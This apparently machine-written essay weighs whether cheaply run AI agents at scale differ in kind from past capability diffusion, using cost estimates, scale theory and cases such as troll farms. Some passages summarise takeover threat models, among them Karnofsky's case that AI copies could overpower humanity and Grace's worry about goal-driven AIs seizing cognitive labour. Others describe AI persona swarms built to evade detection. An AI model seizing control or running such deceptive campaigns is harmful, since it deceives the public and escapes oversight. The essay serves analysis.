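# Does the cheap mass deployment of AI agents differ in kind from earlier spreads of capability?

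## The question, and what would count as a difference in kind

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser, a terminal or an email account. While a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent asked to find cheaper car insurance can look up insurers, fill in their forms, compare the quotes and write to the old company to cancel. Most agents run on a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text. Once the model is trained, anyone who holds it or rents access to it can run many copies at the same time. Each running copy is an instance, and a thousand instances of one model can work on a thousand different tasks. The operator is the person or organisation that deploys and directs them.

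In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems, points out that an employer has to train each new person from scratch, whereas the owner of a model that has learned a job can copy it a million times.

Capability diffusion is the spread of an ability from the few who first had it to many more people or groups. Literacy, photography and desktop printing all spread this way. Societies have been through it often enough to have some idea of what happens. The dispute is over whether large numbers of cheap AI agents are another case of it or change society in ways that no earlier tool in private hands did.

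### Three changes that travel together

People who talk about agents "at scale" usually mix up three changes: more people can do something that few could do before, one person can do far more of it, and the work continues without anyone attending to each act.

Suppose a newcomer who barely writes the local language is looking for a flat in a foreign city. An agent can help them send a landlord a good letter, which is a plain case of capability diffusion. It can also write to all four hundred landlords who are advertising, answer their replies overnight, agree to a viewing and give assurances about pets, all without the newcomer reading a word. These uses affect landlords differently. Better letters from serious applicants create no extra work for a landlord. But if everyone looking for a flat writes to every landlord, each landlord has to sort through the letters to find the serious applicants.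 And if no person read an assurance before it was sent, it is unclear who gave it.

The three changes can also occur separately. Decades ago, mail-merge software let people send many more letters without making anyone a better writer. Carlini's list of worries divides along these lines. One worry is that an amateur does serious harm with a model's help, which is diffusion. Another is mass surveillance by states and large companies, which involves no diffusion because they already have the cameras and wiretaps. On his account, they lack cheap labour to go through what they collect. A finding that agents hardly help amateurs would therefore not weaken his argument about surveillance.

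### The claim, and the reply to it

Bruce Schneier, who writes about security and its politics, wrote on his blog, Schneier on Security (2024), that AI will affect every part of society, mostly by doing things that people already do perfectly well. But he argues that a task changes when a machine takes it over, and he looks for the change along four dimensions: speed, scale (how much at once), scope (how many sorts of task) and sophistication (how complicated a strategy the machine can follow). He had argued more bluntly in *The Coming AI Hackers* (Belfer Center, 2021) that AI systems would find and exploit weak points in social, economic and political systems so fast and so widely that the difference would be one of kind and not just of degree.

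Schneier's example for speed is the stock market, where trading machines cause trouble because they are faster than people, not because they are better. High-frequency trading is a useful case because it is old enough to have a record. An essay at Berfrois describes a market-making algorithm, a program that stands ready both to buy and to sell, which buys a hundred shares at $31.50 and sells them at $31.51, for a profit of one dollar before costs. No human dealer could make a living from that, but the largest firms trade hundreds of millions or even billions of shares a day, which is enough to make it a business. Human dealers profited from the gap between buying and selling prices long before computers, so the method is old. But trades now happen too quickly for a person to approve or stop each one, and exchanges depend on automatic halts. A difference of degree in speed has therefore removed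 one form of supervision, though this example alone can't settle whether that amounts to a difference in kind.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, breaks the claim into two parts in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys* (2026). The first is about the supply of useful thinking, which has so far come almost entirely from human brains and has therefore been slow to increase and expensive to use. Grace argues that AI industrialises this supply, and she likens the shift to the one from gathering wild plants to farming. She grants that there may be nothing conceptually new in this part, but holds that the quantities matter anyway. The second part is about who does the thinking. Grace uses "guy" to mean anything that has its own goals and acts on them in the world. Until now only human procreation could add guys who mattered strategically, so their number in the world could not jump.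 A particular place could take in many at once, and she notes that societies have historically treated a large influx with great concern. With AI the world total can jump too, and nobody knows well what the newcomers will value. She doubts that any one of these changes would threaten human survival on its own, but she fears that the new guys will end up controlling the glut of cognitive labour.

The first half applies to the cheap mass deployment of any agent that works at all. The second applies only to the extent that agents come to act on goals their operators did not give them, because an agent that does exactly what its operator wants adds labour but does not add a guy.

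Carlini's argument assumes less about the future than Grace's does. He argues that efficiency is enough for attacks to do damage, because an attacker can target many more people for the same money. The attacks he expects don't take unusual intelligence, and he adds that models do not refuse the work. He also expects harm without attackers, because firms will give models jobs they cannot quite do. He finds it entirely plausible that this will cause a billion dollars of damage spread over a few hundred million people, or a few dollars each.

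The reply is that large organisations of people using ordinary software already do, in bulk, what these writers describe. The record of those organisations is therefore an adequate baseline for judging agents, and only what agents add to it needs a new explanation.

### "More" and "different"

Both sides can claim the same facts as support, so the argument needs a test that does not depend on how impressive the numbers sound. The American law professors McKenna and Hartzog (2026) supply one in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*. They distinguish "scale is more", where the same types of effect grow as the activity grows, from "scale is different", where new types of effect appear once the activity passes some amount. Carlini's example of a few dollars lost per person is a case of "scale is more", at least as he describes it, because the huge total is a sum of small losses of one type.

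Harm need not grow in proportion to the activity. Ohm (2018) complains in *Regulating at Scale* that most laws assume a company twice as large is only twice as harmful. His example is penalties that charge a fixed $10,000 for each victim of a wiretap. He thinks the harm from very large platforms rises much faster than that. McKenna and Hartzog agree with him about platforms, because they think size gives platforms new sorts of power. On their definition, though, a harm does not become different in kind merely because it grows faster than the activity.

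Vaccination is McKenna and Hartzog's clearest example of a difference in kind. Once a large enough share of a population is immune, a disease can no longer spread through it, and vaccinating a single patient cannot produce this protection. They argue that a country 80% of the way to the threshold does not have 80% of herd immunity. Vaccination below the threshold still slows a disease down, though, so even here the line is less sharp than they draw it. Low uptake also has a distinct effect, because the virus keeps circulating and can mutate into strains that the existing vaccine does not cover.

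McKenna and Hartzog name four signs that scale has become different. The affected population may change, as when a company collects data from some people and uses conclusions drawn from it against others. New problems may emerge. Bias in one employer's hiring system may deny an applicant a job, but the same bias in every employer's system shuts the applicant out of a career. Old assumptions about costs and benefits may fail. Taking notes on public web pages was harmless largely because nobody had time to take as many as a scraping program can. Remedies may also stop working, as private lawsuits over single deceptions do when misinformation is automated. They do not claim that the list is complete or that its items are wholly separate.

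They also rule out treating a new legal response to agents as evidence of a new kind of effect. Lawmakers often step in simply because a familiar harm has grown until it outweighs the benefit. A change in the law is not enough to meet the fourth sign, which requires that a remedy that works on a few cases fails on many, even when officials apply more of it.

"Different" also doesn't mean "worse". Quiet electric cars endangered pedestrians who listened for engines, so regulators required artificial engine noise. McKenna and Hartzog suggest that if nearly every car were electric, people might stop listening for engines, and the case for the rule would weaken.

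### Robots on the sidewalk

Sidewalk delivery robots are one of McKenna and Hartzog's examples of a new problem. A few are annoying, but enough of them can clog the sidewalks until a walkable neighbourhood is no longer walkable. They take the example no further, but something close to a test of it has taken place in Chicago, where the robots began to appear in some neighbourhoods in late 2024. Other cities have argued over them too. Some of the remaining three signs fit the robots better than others.

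The idea of failed assumptions fits Chicago's delivery robots well. The City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council* described a small-scale programme when the council approved a trial. The robots might replace delivery trips by vehicle and support local businesses, and officials would check whether they inconvenienced anyone else on the sidewalk. Those were sensible things to weigh for a handful of robots. Ainsley Harris, who walks with a stroller and a dog, thought the first one she saw was "kind of cute", according to WBEZ Chicago's *What to know about Chicago's delivery robots and the debate over them* (2026), but her view changed when the robots multiplied in her neighbourhood. Wilkins reports in *Large Area of Chicago Bans Delivery Robots After Resident Outcry* that the fleet that arrived late in 2025 clogged sidewalks and injured residents.

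Not every complaint from Chicago is evidence that large numbers of robots create a difference in kind. Government Technology quotes Kyle Lucas, of the pedestrian group Better Streets Chicago, calling robots that smashed into bus shelters "a problem that didn't exist before." The problem is new, but one robot can cause it, and a hundred robots will only cause more of the same damage. Crowding, by contrast, happens only when there are many robots. It is easy to make the same mistake about agents by treating a single agent's new abilities as proof of what a million agents change.

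The population sign is weak here. Toronto councillor Kristyn Wong-Tam warned that a proposed robot trial would endanger children, older residents and people with low mobility or low vision, according to The Robot Report. Even one robot puts those it meets at risk, and more robots put more of them at risk, but this is very different from a company drawing conclusions about people whose data it never collected.

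Remedies are the more instructive case. The trial that Toronto was debating would have required each delivery robot to have audible signals, lights, brakes and insurance, and to yield to pedestrians. San Francisco instead limited the number of robots, to three per company and nine in the whole city, according to Fleet Management Weekly's *San Francisco Limits Sidewalk Delivery Robots*. The cap alone shows only that the city wanted fewer robots. The better evidence of a difference in kind is that a hundred robots could each follow rules like Toronto's and still fill a sidewalk.

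### Compared with what?

McKenna and Hartzog's test compares a little of an activity with a lot of the same activity. The dispute over agents is about how they compare with whatever did the work before them. Each argument has to state what that was, because the answer changes with it.

How new the delivery robots are depends on what they are compared with. A fleet that blocks the street is plainly a new kind of nuisance compared with one courier on foot. It is much less new compared with a company's hundred couriers on the same sidewalk, since a hundred people also take up room, though they step aside more easily. Chicago had delivery vans in mind, and compared with those, the robots move the burden from the road to the sidewalk and so from drivers to walkers.

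Whether agents differ in kind depends on what they are compared with, and there are three candidates. Compared with one person working alone, almost anything an operator does with a million instances looks different in kind, and this comparison is implicit in most of the alarming examples. Compared with earlier software, agents add the ability to read replies and act on them. The volume isn't new, since an ordinary mailing program can send a million letters. The hardest comparison for proponents of a difference in kind is the scaled human baseline, which is what large organised groups of people could already do with ordinary software. Grace, herself a proponent, reckons that the chief executive of a large company may indirectly control a million times the thinking that one brain produces. If so, an operator with a million capable agents has roughly what some executives have had for years,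 and any difference in kind has to come from something other than quantity. Grace suggests that it comes from employees keeping back part of their thinking for themselves, which they use to follow politics, bargain and look after their own interests.

Agents can therefore differ in kind from a lone person and from a mailing program, but only in degree from a big firm. The record of one company with a million workers is good evidence about one operator with a million agents, but weaker evidence about a country where a hundred thousand operators each command that much labour. Some effects may depend on the number of operators, just as crowding on a sidewalk depends on the number of robots rather than on how any one robot behaves.

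## How many agents can be run, and at what cost

If a hundred thousand operators each ran a million agents, there would be a hundred billion agents, and nobody has the computers to run that many. The number that present computers can run equals the computing power available for running models divided by the amount one working agent uses, and both figures are uncertain.

### From one model to many instances

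A trained model is a file of numbers. Training produces the file once, at great expense, and afterwards a company can load it onto as many chips as it has. The chips use the file to produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. They can work on many tasks side by side, because the file stays the same for all of them and only the record of each task differs. A new instance therefore takes up only a share of the chips' time:

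instances = (operations per day ÷ operations per token) ÷ tokens per instance per day

Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a calculation of this type in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, written for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI. From press reports, they inferred that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, for running models. That is enough for roughly 10²⁵ arithmetical operations a day. GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. They reached a similar estimate from usage figures. ChatGPT was probably sending about 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Other software that calls on the model adds a quarter to that, bringing the total to 20 trillion. Their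 median estimate was 19 trillion tokens a day.

The number of tokens in a day's work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and on that measure the chips did the work of 80 million people. But a model may need far more tokens than a person to do the same task. When METR, which tests how long a task AI agents can complete, gave GPT-5 software tasks that take a person an hour, the model typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on each. At that rate, eight hours of work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, and the chips did the work of 2.4 to 24 million people. Denain and colleagues combined the two measures and estimated 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

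The estimate covers one company in 2025, and only the tasks that its models could do. Even so, 7 million digital workers is more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, though it comes to only 70 each when divided among 100,000 operators. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If all of it ran a model like GPT-5, the same conversion would give about 22 million digital workers, which is still only 220 per operator.

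A digital worker in this sense is an amount of work, not a running copy. An instance that writes 50 tokens a second without a break would produce 4.3 million tokens a day, so 19 trillion tokens a day would keep about 4.4 million instances running at once. More could run if they spent much of their time waiting for web pages to load.

Forecasts are higher. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a model will be able to run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. *Counting AGIs*, a review of such estimates, quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI matches people generally. It also quotes the researcher Tom Davidson's figures of 3 million copies of GPT-5, which is close to the result of the division, and 30 million of GPT-6,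 which assumes another tenfold increase.

### The computers left over from training

Holden Karnofsky argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it for a while, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already own the machines to run an enormous number of copies.

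Karnofsky took his inputs from a report by Ajeya Cotra that estimates the computing needs of future AI partly by comparison with the brain. He assumed 10³⁰ operations to train the system and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run it. Dividing the first by the second gives 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. He concluded that the developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That would be more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines.

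Karnofsky's estimate is a forecast about a system that he supposed might arrive around 2036. It is large mostly because he assumed a training run of 10³⁰ operations. Performing that many operations in a year would take about 270 times the daily computation that Denain and colleagues attributed to OpenAI for running its models. By Karnofsky's own figure for the computation each copy needs, OpenAI's hardware in 2025 would support about 1.2 million copies. Dividing the training computation by the computation per copy gives a total in copy-years, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took only four months, the same machines could run 900 million copies at a time.

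Critics have objected that the agents may cost too much to run. In late 2024 OpenAI presented o3, a model that does better the longer it reasons before answering. At its highest setting, it cost about $3,000 per puzzle on ARC-AGI, a test of visual reasoning. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* argues that if the first human-level systems are that expensive, Karnofsky's scenario becomes "much less plausible", because their owner could not afford to run as many of them as the scenario requires.

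The philosopher Toby Ord put the objection in general form in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025). If developers improve a model by using 100 times as much computation for each answer, the same chips can run only 1% as many copies. Karnofsky's 300 million would fall to 3 million. Each copy would also cost more, and Ord thinks the first systems that match people at a job might cost more than the people for a while. Researchers could then study these systems, and governments could see them demonstrated, before the systems had much effect on the world. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also expects fewer simultaneous copies if developers use more computation per answer.

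In a comment on the first of these criticisms, Gwern, a writer on AI, makes the good point that a developer can use an expensive model to solve problems and then train a cheaper model on the solutions. A high running cost is then a reason to keep the model in-house until its successors are cheap. If Gwern is right, the period when few copies can be run could pass while the model is still inside one company, and outsiders would get little of the breathing space that Ord hopes for.

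The amount of computation per answer may have a natural limit too. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, which answers a different argument of Ord's, finds that extra computation brings diminishing gains and that performance levels off past a certain number of tokens. Nobody has a reason to pay for computation beyond that point. Ord's division is correct for a given model on a given day, but it can't show how long the model will stay expensive.

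### Falling and rising prices

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Ord used a chart published by METR to calculate what agents cost per hour of human work. An hour here means an hour that a person would need for the task, however long the agent takes. A human software engineer costs $120 an hour on this chart. At the task length where each model was most economical, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour.

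Agents lose much of this advantage on longer tasks. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. o3 cost $350 an hour on tasks of around an hour and a half, the limit of what it could do, and it failed half the time. Ord warns that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates and may be several times too high. He says there is only moderate evidence that the hourly cost of the longest tasks agents can do is rising exponentially.

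Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that new abilities are expensive at first but doubts that they stay so. Ord's comparison includes only models that were among the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show how the price of an ability changes afterwards. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve roughly 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 did as well with 5 million. Its tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell to about a third. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given ability falls very roughly five- to tenfold each year. At the tenfold rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $500 two years later.

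Other estimates of the fall vary widely, largely because they hold different things constant. Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends* tracks the price per token of the cheapest model that reaches a given test score, and finds that it falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. Price per token understates the cost of using models that need more tokens. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each model's price by the number of tokens it used on a whole test, and finds a fall by a factor of five to ten a year. Emberson and Roodman, in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* (2026), report a factor of about 13 a year since 2023 across five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill.

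Gundlach and colleagues also found that running the best models on these tests became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. This is consistent with the falling prices, which are for a fixed level of performance rather than for the best models at the time. On one set of difficult science questions, about half of the measured progress came with higher spending.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) studied the whole market for text and code models, not just the cheapest model at each level of capability. He matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from test scores, and found that the price per token for a given capability fell by about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. All of the fall came from better models entering at similar prices, and the average posted price rose slightly. His index of this price did not fall from January to July 2026.

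The price per completed task matters most to anyone who employs agents, and Zhu could not establish that it fell once he allowed for quality. This does not show that prices held steady. His counts of tokens per task come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which he also had to apply to earlier months, and he says his data cannot test the decline that Emberson and Roodman report. Their decline concerns tests, however, and Epoch AI concedes that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than elsewhere and seem more brittle overall. The evidence for a rapid fall is therefore good for test performance but much weaker for ordinary work.

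### What an eight-hour task costs

At Ord's rate of $120 an hour, an engineer would cost $960 for eight hours of software work. Denain and colleagues used a range of 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, and the geometric mean of that range is about 2.5 million. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) gives prices of $0.40 to $50 per million output tokens, based on price lists consulted on 6 October 2026.

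Output is only part of the cost, because the agent rereads its instructions and earlier work at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) identifies this input as the main cost of coding agents. But providers give a large discount on text the model has just read. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found that, at list prices for one recent model, Kimi K3, output made up less than 4% of the tokens but at least half of the spending. Twice the cost of the output is therefore a fair guess at the total.

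The other entries in the table are assumptions. An engineer spends an hour checking each attempt, and after a failed attempt the work starts over. The expensive and mid-priced models succeed half the time, and the cheapest model succeeds one time in ten.

| | Dearest model | Mid-priced model | Cheapest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million output tokens | $50 | $10 | $0.40 |
| Computing for one attempt | $250 | $50 | $2 |
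| Attempts per success | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Computing per success | $500 | $100 | $20 |
| Checking per success | $240 | $240 | $1,200 |
| Total, against $960 for the engineer | $740 | $340 | $1,220 |

The lowest-priced model is the most expensive way to get the work done, because someone has to read ten attempts to find the good one. If an automatic test could identify the good attempt at no cost, the total would drop to $20, about a fiftieth of the engineer's pay. The highest-priced model saves money only where wages are high. At $75 an hour, the engineer would do the job for $600, while the agent would cost $650, including checking.

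Real bills will differ a good deal from these figures. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* reports large differences in token use even between runs on the same problem. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, a data analysis task cost $8.46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model and $0.055 with GLM. Splitting the task among several agents multiplied the cost by 1.7 to 4, depending on the group of models.

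Success rates matter even more as tasks get longer. The rough model in *Agent economics* assumes that an agent's cost per success grows exponentially with task length, while a person's grows in proportion to it. If the chance of finishing halves with every additional hour of work, a one-hour task takes two attempts on average and an eight-hour task takes 256. The post concludes that cheaper computing barely changes the task length at which people become cheaper than agents. That looks too strong if computing is the only cost, since a tenfold price cut would raise that length by a little over three hours in this example. But if a person has to check every attempt, cheaper computing soon stops helping, and only a more reliable agent can raise it further.

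Agents often still need human help. The investor Tunguz cites a report by OpenAI on its own research, in which people had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months. In Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Kelly Hong describes a November 2026 trial in which Epoch gave six models real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, two of the strongest models then available.

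Agents are now cheap for computer work that takes a person up to about an hour, if the result is easy to check. Denain and colleagues give the example of an hour's debugging, which costs $50 to $100 in wages and $1 to $10 in computing when the model can do it at all. Agents are also cheap when their failures don't hurt the operator. A fraudster, for example, can send messages unchecked because the ones that fool nobody do him little harm. For a day's work that other people will rely on, an agent may still save money, but the saving depends on the wage and the cost of checking, and is far less than a factor of a hundred.

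### Adding agents and adding people

Companies say much more about their spending on agents than about how many they run. In October 2026, Edelman and Emberson found in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. Output has grown much less. By Tunguz's account, OpenAI spent 40 times as much on computing and got three times the hours of work. He pictures an engineer whose peers "field four agents around the clock". Epoch AI reports that one in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI.

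An operator can usually add instances within minutes if a supplier has spare chips. Hiring people takes weeks or months, and new hires then have to learn the job, which takes years in some professions. The operator can also shut the instances down the same evening, without notice or severance pay. This makes short bursts of labour practical, whereas few employers would recruit ten thousand people for an afternoon, even if they could afford the wages.

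One operator can add many agents in minutes, but all operators together cannot, because once the existing chips are busy, more agents require more chips and more data centres. Epoch AI estimates that the largest data centres take about two years to build. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5 times a year. OpenAI's researchers cannot keep doubling their spending every month for long, because at that pace it would grow about 4,000 times in a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. In such a market, one operator's extra agents partly displace another's, or everyone pays more.

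Still, a country's workforce cannot grow anywhere near 2.5 times in a year, although a young company or a wartime army may. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running agents grew even faster than raw computing power, by 4.6 times in the year to November 2026, because newer hardware suits the work better. At that rate, OpenAI's 7 million digital workers would have become about 32 million a year later, provided that each task still took the same amount of computation. Operators can also move this capacity between jobs in a way that employers cannot move people. Chips used for tax returns in the morning can be used in the afternoon for anything else the model can do, whereas a hospital short of nurses has little use for accountants.

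## What large numbers of people could already do

Governments, companies and criminal groups have long directed thousands of people at a time, most of whom had no say in what the work was for. Their record is the scaled human baseline, so anyone who thinks that a million agents would bring something new has to show that these groups could not do it. At full strength, the argument against a difference in kind has five premises:

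1. States, companies and criminal groups already direct thousands or even millions of people, and use software to multiply what each of them does.
2. Societies have had a long time to get used to this, and have laws, filters and habits that keep the harm to a level people can live with.
3. Agents do the same kinds of task. A fraudulent message from an agent has to get past the same spam filter as one from a person, fool the same reader and move the money through the same banks.
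4. What counts against agents is therefore only their marginal risk, the harm they add beyond what existing tools and people already make possible.
5. The record of large organisations predicts how big that addition will be, because it shows what happens when somebody acquires more labour of this sort.

If all five claims are true, large numbers of agents differ from earlier spreads of capability only in degree. No single author makes the argument in this form. The idea of marginal risk comes from research on freely downloadable models, and the claims about defences and familiar tasks come largely from an essay on AI as a normal technology. The argument depends on an inference from the human record to a prediction about agents, and that inference is the easiest part to attack.

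### Counting only the added harm

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, worked out a method for measuring marginal risk. They were writing about models that anyone can download and run. Critics had warned that criminals would use these models for everything from fraud to bioweapons, and Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how much of the danger existed without them. Their method has six steps:

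1. Name the threat, the people behind it and their resources. A lone hacker and an intelligence service need separate analyses.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without the new models.
3. Find out which defences already exist, whether technical, like spam filters, or legal.
4. Look for evidence that the models add harm which those defences do not stop.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, including by using the same models.
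6. State the uncertainties and assumptions behind the answer.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They concluded that none of the six showed by itself that open models had increased the risk, though they did not conclude that the six were wrong.

They also worked through two cases and got opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for programs that search software for security flaws, because attackers had used such programs for years and defenders could use them too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had already made such pictures with Photoshop, and a single Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women. But users could tune a downloadable model to depict a particular person, and then anyone could make the pictures without skill, in some cases on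 a phone.

The reply "people could already do that" addresses only existing harm, so the second case is a problem for anyone who thinks that reply settles the matter. A technology can greatly increase an old harm or add a little of a new one, so the size of the marginal risk does not show whether the technology differs in kind from earlier ones.

Judgements of this sort also go out of date. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models to automate the search for flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) describes a ransomware operation, documented in July 2026, that a language model carried out entirely by itself. Ransomware is a different threat from the one Kapoor and colleagues assessed, but the background had evidently changed within two years. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that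 a comparison made when a model is released cannot settle how much harm will follow, partly because users can remove its protections later. It adds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison with existing tools.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their method cannot deal with risks nobody has thought of. That gap matters more when asking whether AI agents differ in kind than it did in the dispute they addressed, because the method starts from a named threat, and new kinds of effect are what a list of known threats is most likely to omit. It also covers threats one at a time, so it could easily miss an effect that appears only when a hundred thousand operators each do something harmless on its own.

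### AI as a normal technology

Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made much of the rest of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that it will change society over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that its effects will be minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

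Narayanan and Kapoor base their case for slow change on a distinction between four things. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products, adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use one, and diffusion is the wider social process through which use spreads. Invention can move quickly while the other three lag. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the production line and change how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same lag in AI. By August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but most used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

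On misuse, they argue that the main defences have to be where attacks arrive, not inside the model, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster. Email filters, browser warnings, operating system protections and staff training took decades to become effective against human attackers, and they work much the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the message. This is good evidence that existing defences will carry over to agents, at least where the attack itself stays the same.

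The normal-technology thesis predicts that societies will adapt to new effects. It gives weaker support to the claim that none will appear. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the internet created new classes of attack, such as worms, which are programs that spread by themselves through a network. Fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines, and for a short time attackers had the advantage. Defenders recovered through better software and faster repairs, without restricting who could own a computer. On this account, a technology can be normal and still produce the kind of effect that McKenna and Hartzog call "scale is different".

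### Propaganda offices and scam compounds

The Chinese government's paid commenters are probably the best-known case of mass propaganda by hand. People had long suspected the government of hiring as many as 2 million of them, nicknamed the "50c party" after their rumoured pay of half a yuan (about $0.08) per post. King, Pan and Roberts estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million social media comments a year (*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, 2017). News stories about an earlier version of the paper, such as MPR News' *Study* (2016), reported 488 million.

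The researchers studied leaked emails from a propaganda office in the district of Zhanggong and found an operation different from the one people had imagined. More than 99% of the posts in their sample came from government offices, not freelancers, according to CCAS's *China-Internal* (2016), a briefing from an Indian research centre. The people writing the posts mostly tried to distract the public rather than argue with critics.

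The rumoured rate was apparently wrong, but it gives a rough idea of what this much writing costs. At $0.08 each, 448 million posts come to about $36 million a year. Suppose an agent produces 1,000 tokens for each post, including any reasoning, and the text it reads doubles the bill. At $10 per million tokens, a mid-range price in October 2026, the same posts would cost about $9 million. With the cheapest models, at $0.40 per million, they would cost about $360,000. A large government hardly needs the saving. But a small party or a mining company that could never have afforded $36 million for fake comments might well afford $360,000, so the change is greatest for groups with no history of doing this.

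Writing a lot of posts also does not guarantee changing anyone's mind. Eady and colleagues (2023) studied the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake American accounts on Twitter during the 2016 election. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) summarises the evidence as showing that one percent of users saw 70% of the material, and that it had no measurable effect on opinions or turnout. The study could have missed a small effect, and Twitter was only one of the places where Americans saw political messages. Still, the finding is a reason not to judge an operation's influence by how much it posts.

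In parts of South-East Asia, gangs hold people in guarded compounds and force them to cheat strangers online, often through weeks of friendly or romantic messages before anyone mentions money. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and around 100,000 in Cambodia might be in this position. Criminals can therefore already defraud large numbers of victims at once through long personal conversations, without AI agents.

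The compounds also suggest that this labour was hard to get. Gangs would have little reason to traffic and guard people if enough volunteers would do the job for the pay on offer. A compound is a physical site with neighbours, some of its prisoners escape, and police can raid it. AI agents running on rented chips avoid these risks, although the company renting out the chips may notice what they are being used for. Computing power would not be much of an obstacle either, since the two UN figures together equal about 3% of the 7 million digital workers that Denain and colleagues estimated for OpenAI alone in 2025.

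### Fabricated crowds

Schroeder and colleagues think agents will change influence campaigns far more than this record suggests. They blame the Russian operation's failure on human labour, blunt messages and slow revision, and argue that language models remove all three limits. A version of their paper appeared in *Science* in 2026.

They expect one operator to run thousands of personas that coordinate as they go. The agents would map who talks to whom in an online community and join it with messages suited to its members. Each persona would write in its own style and at its own hours, making the group harder to detect, because platforms usually find fake accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike. The operator could test many versions of a message and spread the one that worked best. The personas could stay for months or years and gain the members' trust.

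The most important result would be a fabricated consensus. People judge what is reasonable partly by what others seem to believe, so a reader who sees the same opinion from many apparently separate people may take it for the majority view. A crowd's judgement is worth more than one person's only when its members judge independently, and a thousand personas run by one operator add no independent judgement. Schroeder and colleagues also fear mass harassment that looks like spontaneous outrage, and fake discussions that end up in the training data of future models.

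A fabricated consensus meets McKenna and Hartzog's definition of a difference in kind, because enough fake supporters can create the appearance of a majority that one alone could not. But that difference depends on the number of fake voices, and the Chinese government produced hundreds of millions of posts a year without agents. To differ in kind from what an organisation of that size can do, agents would have to contribute something besides numbers, such as personas that platforms cannot tell apart from real people or messages that improve by the hour. Human troll farms can do both to some extent, but more slowly and at greater expense.

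China's example also counts against the idea that a lack of labour held earlier campaigns back. Its government had plenty of staff but chose to change the subject instead of answering critics. Perhaps it would have argued if it had had better writers, but it may also have learned that arguing draws attention to the complaint.

### Persuasive power and audience

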